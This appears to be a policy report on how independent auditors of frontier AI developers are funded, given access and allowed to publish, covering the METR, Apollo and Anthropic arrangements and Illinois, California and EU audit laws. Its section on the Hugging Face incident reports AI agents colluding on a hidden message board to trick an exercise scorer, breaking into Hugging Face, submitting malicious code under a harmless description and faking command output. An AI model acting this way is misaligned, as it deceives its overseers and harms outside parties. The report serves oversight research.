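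An AI developer that lets an assessor work inside the company should take care over who employs them, because an assessor whose salary, promotion and desk all depend on the developer would be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. Having an outside body pay the assessor and receive their reports directly would avoid this.

### Independence rules for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for AI auditors that borrow from accounting and aviation. Some are straightforward, such as separating auditing from consulting for the same client, but others are harder to apply because the field is small.

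| Source of pressure | Proposed rule | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| One large client | No single client provides a material share of the auditor's revenue | Few companies develop the most capable models |
| The fee | Payment never depends on the findings | The auditor may still want the next contract |
| Shares | Lead auditors own no shares in the company directly, and everyone else discloses theirs | Many experts own shares that they cannot sell quickly |
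| Jobs | Staff wait before moving between auditor and developer, in either direction | A long wait would exclude people who are hard to replace |

Several of these ideas also appear in AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating the most capable AI systems. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight research and evaluation organisations, including METR and RAND, founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay cannot depend on its results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

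Disclosure helps a reader decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't give the evaluator a reason to write a better one. In Gujarat, for example, everyone knew that the plants paid their auditors. The forum also can't make anyone follow its standard, which evaluators wrote for themselves. Likewise, some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. They know the practical problems better than most people, but they would also gain if more developers had to buy audits.

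### Money, shares and jobs

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most organisations that assess AI models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, at the start of 2026, only a few hundred people worldwide specialised in evaluating the safety of the most capable models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20.

Organisations this small can easily come to depend on one client. Brundage and his co-authors guess that a moderately thorough audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, an evaluator with 20 staff has a budget of $5 million, and a $1 million audit would cover 20 percent of it. The same audit would cover 8 percent of the budget of an evaluator with 50 staff. Other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees, and only the smaller evaluator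 would exceed those thresholds.

A strict limit would therefore favour large evaluators and could reduce the number of evaluators in the industry. It could also push them all towards the same customers. An auditor whose clients paid equal fees would need at least seven to keep each below 15 percent. If it worked only for leading AI developers, it would have to serve most of the industry, and an error in its methods could spread as widely as Irregular's did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. Taking on other work seems better, because it reduces an auditor's dependence on any one developer without making every developer depend on the same auditor.

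Government bodies don't depend on developers' fees. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year of public money. Philanthropic funding also protects an evaluator from pressure by its clients, although donors can stop giving. Neither source of funding protects an evaluator from losing access to a developer's next model, which can matter to it as much as a fee.

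Shares are harder to deal with than fees because they belong to individuals. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some assessors may come from AI companies, and that such people usually cannot sell their shares for a certain period. If an assessor still held $2 million of shares in a developer, a critical report that lowered the company's value by 5 percent would cost her $100,000, even if her employer had no financial tie to the developer. Brundage and colleagues would allow such a person to contribute as a specialist, with disclosure, but not to lead the audit. That is a reasonable compromise for work that others can repeat, such as running a test, but it is less reassuring if no one else on the team can interpret the result.

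The prospect of a future job is harder still to regulate, since no money changes hands until the audit is over. Gujarat's rules stopped a plant from rewarding an audit firm with the next contract, but would not have stopped it from hiring the engineer who wrote the report. AI developers compete to hire the few people who evaluate their models, so an assessor may reasonably expect an offer one day and be reluctant to delay a launch. A waiting period between the audit and the job makes the offer less valuable. A public register of auditors' affiliations, which Brundage and colleagues also suggest, would at least let outsiders see how often such moves happen and whether they follow favourable reports.

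### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

The usual counterargument is that an auditor has reason to be honest whoever pays it, because one that signs false reports will eventually lose its credibility and then its customers. This argument is strongest for a well-known auditor with many clients, which would lose far more in a scandal than any one client brings in. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

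But an auditor's reputation matters most to whoever hires it. A global brand that wants to avoid a scandal over factory conditions will look for a strict auditor, while a polluting plant will look for a lenient one. In Gujarat the plants hired the auditors, and false reports were common even though some plants paid extra for accuracy.

Fame has not been enough to keep assessors impartial in other fields either. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Credit rating agencies are few and famous, but Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that suggests money influenced them too. The study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency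 paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Reputation also keeps an auditor honest only if someone finds its mistakes. Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor $2 million in extra business, and exposure would cost it $20 million. Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. If back-checks always caught false reports, repeating one audit in five, as in Gujarat, would be more than enough to make leniency unprofitable. Without back-checks, an auditor that wrongly calls an AI model safe may never be exposed, because the failure it missed may be rare or look like somebody else's fault.

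Reputation helps when used alongside back-checks, but it is a poor substitute for them. More competition among auditors doesn't solve the problem either. Short and colleagues cite earlier research that found auditors were more lax when they faced more competition. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, which competed mainly on price. A larger supply of AI auditors would make bad ones easier to replace, but it would also help developers replace strict ones if developers choose their own auditors.

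### Who should run a common fund?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million for each of the largest companies on 2025 figures. Even the lower amount would pay for up to ten audits at $1 million each, so money is not the main obstacle.

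*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for private bodies that would certify AI developers under a government licence. Regulators should require companies to fund the evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator or influence the result. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI, but endorse none of them because there is so little evidence. They want progress by the end of 2026, before the present arrangement becomes too established to change.

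An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, which gives it a reason to assess risks accurately, but only those that could lead to claims it would have to pay. It has little reason to fund a search for harms that its policy excludes, or for disasters so large that it could not pay the claims. It could therefore be a good source of information about a claims assistant that gives wrong answers, but a poor one about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

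Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, should provide the first money for a common fund and bring the founding members together, and that an independent non-profit should then run the fund. If the developers could replace the non-profit's directors or withhold their contributions, they would regain as a group the influence that each had given up. A compulsory levy would therefore be safer than voluntary contributions.

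The fund would also become a single point of failure if it chose every assessor. A mistake in its list of approved methods would affect every audit, and an assessor it disliked would have nowhere else to find work. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors and giving them a protected way to report interference. The fund should also set aside money to repeat some audits, which would bring it closer to what worked in Gujarat.

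### From smokestacks to AI models

Gujarat's most direct lesson for AI is that the same auditor can write different reports depending on who pays. This problem is not specific to pollution audits, so a regulator has good reason to distrust a clean report from an evaluator that the developer chose and can drop, even if the evaluator has done excellent work for others.

Some back-checks would be easier to do on AI models than on industrial plants. In Gujarat, an engineer had to climb to the same chimney days later, when the plant might have been burning something else. A second evaluator can repeat a test on the same version of a model within hours, if the developer keeps that version available. The Gujarat plants also knew the dates of their regular audits and could switch on their pollution filters for the day, so the back-checks were unannounced. A developer can likewise prepare for a test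 it expects, so a second evaluator should also run some tests that the developer has not seen.

An accuracy bonus would be much harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat measured in milligrams and compared the result with a legal limit, but Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most capable AI systems. If two competent evaluators disagree about whether a model's behaviour is reckless, neither is clearly right. A bonus for agreeing with the back-check would encourage the first evaluator to guess what the second will say, and an evaluator who noticed something unusual would lose money. A bonus makes more sense for narrow questions with a checkable answer, such as how many of 500 forbidden requests a model obeyed.

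Random assignment would also achieve less for AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the work. If only three evaluators can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, the developer will soon know all of them, and each will expect to work with that developer again. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is expensive to start with a new client, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments seem right for AI too, with individual staff changing during the assignment.

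Plants in the Gujarat experiment cut their pollution where they expected the state pollution board to punish them. If an AI regulator never imposes penalties, honest audit reports may not improve conduct as they did in the experiment.

Fixed fees and random assignment also don't prevent bias from an evaluator's own convictions. Some people who assess AI believe it could kill everyone, and others believe that such fears are holding back a great benefit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Most engineers in Gujarat are unlikely to have had strong convictions about what a pollution reading should be. An AI evaluator, however, may read an ambiguous transcript to fit her beliefs, and a donor who shares them will not correct her.

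An auditor that relies on AI tools may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that auditor and audited system increasingly use models from the same family, and that models tend to favour their own outputs. An auditor and the company it audits could therefore make the same mistake even if they have no financial connection. The paper argues for grading an auditor's independence instead of declaring it, since a financially independent auditor may still use tools that are not independent of the system it audits.

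AI audits differ from the Gujarat audits most in where the evidence comes from. An auditor in Gujarat could measure the smoke in a plant's chimney with an instrument, without asking the plant for its records. An AI auditor usually works from logs and other records that the audited system produced and that the developer or the company hosting the model could alter. Random assignment and a generous fee would make an AI auditor more willing to report what she finds, but the developer would still decide much of what she could see.

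## How the audited company controls access and publication

An honest auditor that takes no money from the company it checks can still reach the wrong conclusion, because the company decides which systems, records and staff it sees. METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of developers' models, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it access to the models and free tokens (the units of text by which they normally charge). Its work at OpenAI in 2026 therefore shows how a company's control over access can affect an audit even when the auditor charges no fee.

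### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, study how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in total.

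*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. The reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

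The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI told a security conference that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. A reader who saw only that week's data could easily mistake several months of such behaviour for a single incident.

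OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the account's length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, and the investigators relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so the two documents do not independently confirm each other. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication and did not check its claims.

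The investigators also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test whether it would do the same under different conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal in which METR asks for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

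Lack of time caused a different kind of error. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts. Even working all six days on site, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, or one about every seven minutes, to finish them. Instead they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quoted an example from the full report in which one of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious. The investigators found no sign that either AI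 was lying, but they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5 percent of the attack.

Agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7 percent of the transcripts used as evidence. The investigators found these fakes easy to spot and saw no sign that agents had altered the original source of the transcripts. More time would have helped the investigators read the transcripts, but to catch a convincing fake they would have needed a separate record of what the machines did.

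### Which records, and which people

A company can mislead an assessor through its choice of records without deliberately hiding anything. If an assessor reads n transcripts chosen at random and the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance that she finds none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If she finds no sabotage in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, she can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

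That figure applies only to the records she drew from. If the company left out one team's agents, which produce a tenth of all transcripts, her result would be the same even if every one of those agents were committing sabotage. Reading 10,000 transcripts instead of 1,000 would make the figure more impressive, but it would still not cover the missing transcripts. The company may not know about the omission either, as when Anthropic overlooked a set of its own transcripts in July.

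Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees are often the ones who can point out that something is missing. She was criticising agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

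OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an assessor can't ask for employees she doesn't know about, and an employee who contacts her about a problem has to accept that his employer will find out.

Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, an engineer might mention that his team switched off a monitor for two weekends. If Apollo finds the logs, it can report this. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps one employee's misunderstanding from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI block any true statement that Apollo can't verify independently.

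### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees have a recent reason to be careful with outsiders. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said working with independent safety organisations remained core to its safety work.

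The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The two accounts may describe the same events, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information while talking to an evaluator. Nothing public shows what the three shared, or whether OpenAI enforces the rule when employees talk to people other than safety evaluators.

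Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. He had just lost his job, so he is not a neutral witness. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him, employees who don't know exactly what he did wrong will probably say less to an assessor than the rules allow, whatever legal protection they have.

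### What the public may read

If the company controls publication, the public can get a false impression even when assessors see everything they need. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the four that come out badly. The public then reads six favourable reviews, all of them honest. If assessors may at least say that a review took place and that the company stopped its release, readers will know that four reviews were withheld.

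METR's terms have varied widely. METR (2025) and METR (2026) each open with a note that OpenAI had to approve the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, these companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports the terms of a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that METR ran with Redwood.

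| METR's work | The company's control over publication | What METR could tell readers about that control |
|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's tests of an open model, October 2025 | Approval of the text | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Risk report on four developers, February to March 2026 | Approval of private evidence, but no editing | Whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions |
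| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval of the text by OpenAI's communications and legal staff | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Broad summary only, with redactions | Nothing about individual redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redactions | Whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions |
| Work inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |

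These rights varied from project to project and did not steadily improve. OpenAI had more control over METR's June evaluation than over the risk report a few months earlier, and it gave METR different rights in two projects that summer. A reader therefore can't judge a report's independence from METR's name and has to look up the terms of that project.

METR's statement about redactions is a good invention, because it tells readers whether a company has removed important evidence. In the August report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. That makes one LessWrong reader's complaint about OpenAI's "broad editorial control" look exaggerated. However, METR can vouch only for information it saw, not for records that OpenAI never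 handed over.

### OpenAI's four agreements

The table below sets out the November agreements. It draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted by thezvi, with details about staff and withholding from Mother Jones and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. "Left open" means that OpenAI's description of the work does not include that term.

| Assessor | Access | Duration | Staff it may speak to | What OpenAI may withhold | Publication |
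|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Four months, with a team of six | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Material that is infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property, but not material that is merely unfavourable | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo may explain |
| METR | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Left open | Left open | Anything outside the agreed access | Left open |
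| Transluce | Tests of models' alignment, their results and selected models | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers OpenAI approves | Anything it has not approved | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Left open | Left open | Left open | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

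(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks.)

These agreements will give OpenAI's managers four sets of expert findings, but the public will get fewer. Goodfire writes mainly for people at OpenAI, so it is closer to a contractor than to an assessor. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which outsiders have no other way to test. For those models, the public will depend mostly on Apollo and, if its terms allow, METR.

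The four assessors also have different questions to answer. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developer, whether strong tests provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests. This division covers more questions than four studies of the same one would, but if Transluce wrongly concludes that the tests are sound, no other assessor is assigned to catch the error.

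All four get their evidence from OpenAI. If OpenAI's monitoring software failed to record some kind of action, that action would be missing from both the flagged behaviour that Apollo receives and the monitoring records that METR receives. METR has some protection because it can also search the raw transcripts of the run, and OpenAI has asked it to look for failures that existing monitors missed. The protection would be stronger if Apollo and METR could examine some of the same material separately and compare their results.

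As thezvi points out, nobody in this group is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The four agreements give the public no way to find out whether it does.

### The September promise and its results

The agreements fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. In September Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's at Anthropic, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Balesni recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's public commitment, and he says nobody had a good answer.

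In October, METR published a proposal with a more detailed standard for assessing alignment. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, METR said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than this proposal, which envisaged a broad survey of misalignment rather than the study of one run.

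OpenAI says in its defence that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that the work supports the voluntary White House accord it signed in September. Those are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised more, and OpenAI has set no date for providing it.

Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, and the company can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. No more than three days earlier, Reuters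 had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over publication, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR is the only evaluator with these rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A middle tier of evaluators will get more information and won't need approval to publish. Faculty was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. It is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter.

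Even METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. The exclusion of customer data matters most to anyone who deploys Claude, because it prevents METR from seeing how customers use it. A hospital or insurer therefore cannot rely on the evaluators inside Anthropic to watch its deployment. If Anthropic's lawyers run the internal inquiry after an incident, some of the findings may also be privileged and so withheld from METR.

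### Reasons for secrecy

The companies have secrets to protect, and they fear that an evaluator who works inside one developer could carry its methods to a rival. This worry is reasonable because METR works with several developers. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

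Evaluators can also expose secrets by accident. Attackers were able to steal METR's key in March because one of its researchers had put an AI-written application online with a fault that silently disabled its login check. METR (2026) also found that the attackers could have seen some sensitive model output, although it believes they did not.

Each of these reasons justifies only some limits. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the two outside researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building, which protected the code while still letting them read it. The risk of theft is a much weaker reason for the company to choose which employees an assessor may interview, and an escort who listens in may discourage the employee from speaking. METR has asked for private interviews.

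A company can be justified in keeping dangerous details secret for a while. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring weaknesses found in the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. Publishing the full report before OpenAI fixed the weaknesses would have been reckless. OpenAI has since said that it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. If an outsider confirmed the fixes, OpenAI would have much less reason to keep the old weaknesses secret.

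Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same fact may be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging a risk. For instance, a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read. An assessor who can't see the design has to take part of that on trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside may read. The first seems safer, because AI summaries misled investigators in August even though they could check the original transcripts, and outside assessors could not check the withheld material.

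Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to remove, and that the published version record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Under Anthropic's terms, the company decides what to redact and METR may criticise those decisions publicly. This is a weaker check than an outside decision, but the company risks public criticism if it removes something merely because it is embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that some people with power to act would still see the evidence redacted from the public version.

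### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an auditor had to take on trust, which readers can't tell from the phrase "independently audited."

- AAL-1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
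- AAL-3 takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would allow an auditor to rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. It is not feasible yet either.

By these descriptions, OpenAI's November agreements are closest to AAL-1, because each covers particular models, tests or training runs and depends on material that OpenAI selects. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is nearer to AAL-2, because METR can examine the company's practices and Anthropic's employees can volunteer information.

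To provide greater assurance, an auditor needs some way to tell whether the records are complete. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should see how computing power is allocated, which could help. If the transcripts account for only 90 percent of the computing time that a company's agents used, the auditor knows that records for the other tenth are missing and can ask for them. The auditor would still need a measurement of computing time that the company couldn't easily alter.

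Auditors also need continuing access. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months. If OpenAI changes its training methods after that, Apollo's reports will describe the old ones, and Apollo may have no way of knowing.

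## What laws and voluntary agreements require of auditors

METR's terms at Anthropic and OpenAI come from private agreements, so each company can offer different ones next time. A law can set the same terms for everyone. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, under SB 315. California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September, SB 813 and AB 1405. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The European Union has older rules in its AI Act and Digital Services Act.

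None of these rules requires a company to have more than one auditor. The last column of the table shows whether, under each rule, one auditor could lawfully be the authority's only source of information apart from the company itself.

| Rule | Who appoints the auditor, and how many | Who pays | Limits on tenure and other business | Who receives the full report | Can the authority look for itself? | One auditor as the only other source? |
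|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, one a year | Developer | No tenure limit, no financial interest in each other | Developer (the state gets a redacted copy) | The act gives it no such power | Yes, unless an employee or a member of the public comes forward |
| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an audit | Company may pay | No tenure limit, no dependence on the company | Not specified | No | No auditor has to send the state its findings |
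| California AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit | Company may pay | No tenure limit, no auditing of one's own work | Company | Only to investigate an auditor | No auditor has to send the state its findings |
| White House accord | Company, at least one | Not specified | None specified | A committee of the company's board | The accord gives it no such power | No authority receives a report, but the board could rely on one auditor |
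| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Company chooses one approved body, for some systems only | Company | No tenure limit, no consulting that threatens independence | Company (authorities can demand the documents) | Yes | Only if the authority doesn't use its powers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, if it wants outside experts | Commission | Experts must be independent | Commission | Yes | Only if the Commission chooses to rely on one |
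| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform, one a year | Platform | Ten years in a row, no related work for a year before or after | Platform, national regulator and Commission | Yes | Only if the Commission doesn't use its powers |

New York's RAISE Act is not in the table because it requires no independent audit, and neither does California's main law on the most capable models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York will therefore depend mainly on what developers report about themselves. The law firm adds that the RAISE Act, unlike the California and Illinois laws, has no whistleblower provisions.

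### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. From 2028, an outside auditor must check every year that the developer has done so. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority.

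The auditor doesn't have to test a model. The developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the developer decides how much risk to accept. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a lax framework.

The audit may also be narrower than Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests when it describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The act's text limits the audit to one section, and the duty to report serious incidents is in another. An auditor who examines internal controls may well look at how the developer handles incidents, but the act doesn't clearly require her to check whether the developer reported them all.

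The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly break this rule. The rule is less clear on whether Accenture, a business partner of Anthropic, could audit it. METR's position is also unclear. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has disclosed that free use of AI companies' products gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. A strict reading might exclude both organisations, while a loose one might allow an auditor that earns most of its income from consulting for the developer.

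The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these on its premises, and can forbid notes and copies. The act sets no minimum time for the work, which could matter because developers often give evaluators very little time. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model and got four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. A yearly audit need not be tied to a launch date, so it should be less rushed.

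### What Illinois will not see

The auditor gives its full report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

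The state will therefore usually know that something has been left out but be unable to read it. No provision requires the developer to hand over the full report, though the act's drafters evidently thought the state might sometimes have one, because they exempted any full report the state holds from freedom of information requests. The attorney general might obtain the report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

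Developers will also have to send the Illinois agency a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models every three months, or on another schedule they propose. They will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Both reports come from the developer, so they give the state more information but not a second source. Employees who work on such risks will be able to go to the state directly, and members of the public will be able to report incidents.

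The act defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that many serious events would not count. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the act defines catastrophic harm as a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-ins during Irregular's tests probably would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the models attacked other organisations rather than deceiving their developers, so the state could have first learned of them from the press even if the act had been in force.

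The audit might not have revealed them either, and it leaves out most of the organizations between a developer and a user. It does not cover an insurer that deploys a claims assistant, or the integrator that runs it, unless they train very large models themselves. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an auditor has little reason to ask about Claude's military use.

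The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues guessed that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than one that commissioned it, unless a court treated the missing report as a separate violation. Bad publicity will probably persuade most developers to comply. However, the act has no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report.

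A developer could eventually follow a federal rule instead of undergoing the Illinois audit, but only if Illinois has accepted the rule as equivalent. The rule would have to require outside audits about as strict as the state's, or stricter. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it leaves almost every detail to the companies.

### California's voluntary audits

California's SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving them and procedures for removing them. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one.

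The company being assessed may choose and pay the IVO, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an IVO is free of the company's control and manages its conflicts of interest. It can consider misleading reports, weak cybersecurity or poor record-keeping when deciding whether to remove an IVO.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. The report does not have to include anything the IVO found at the companies it assessed, so California will not learn whether an IVO found a dangerous model unless the IVO or its client volunteers the information. A regulator comparing IVOs would have to rely on their descriptions of themselves.

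Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. In one, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have approved the private bodies, and courts would have started by presuming that a certified developer sued for injury or damage had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. This prevents one favourable certificate from deciding a lawsuit, but developers lose most of their reason to volunteer.

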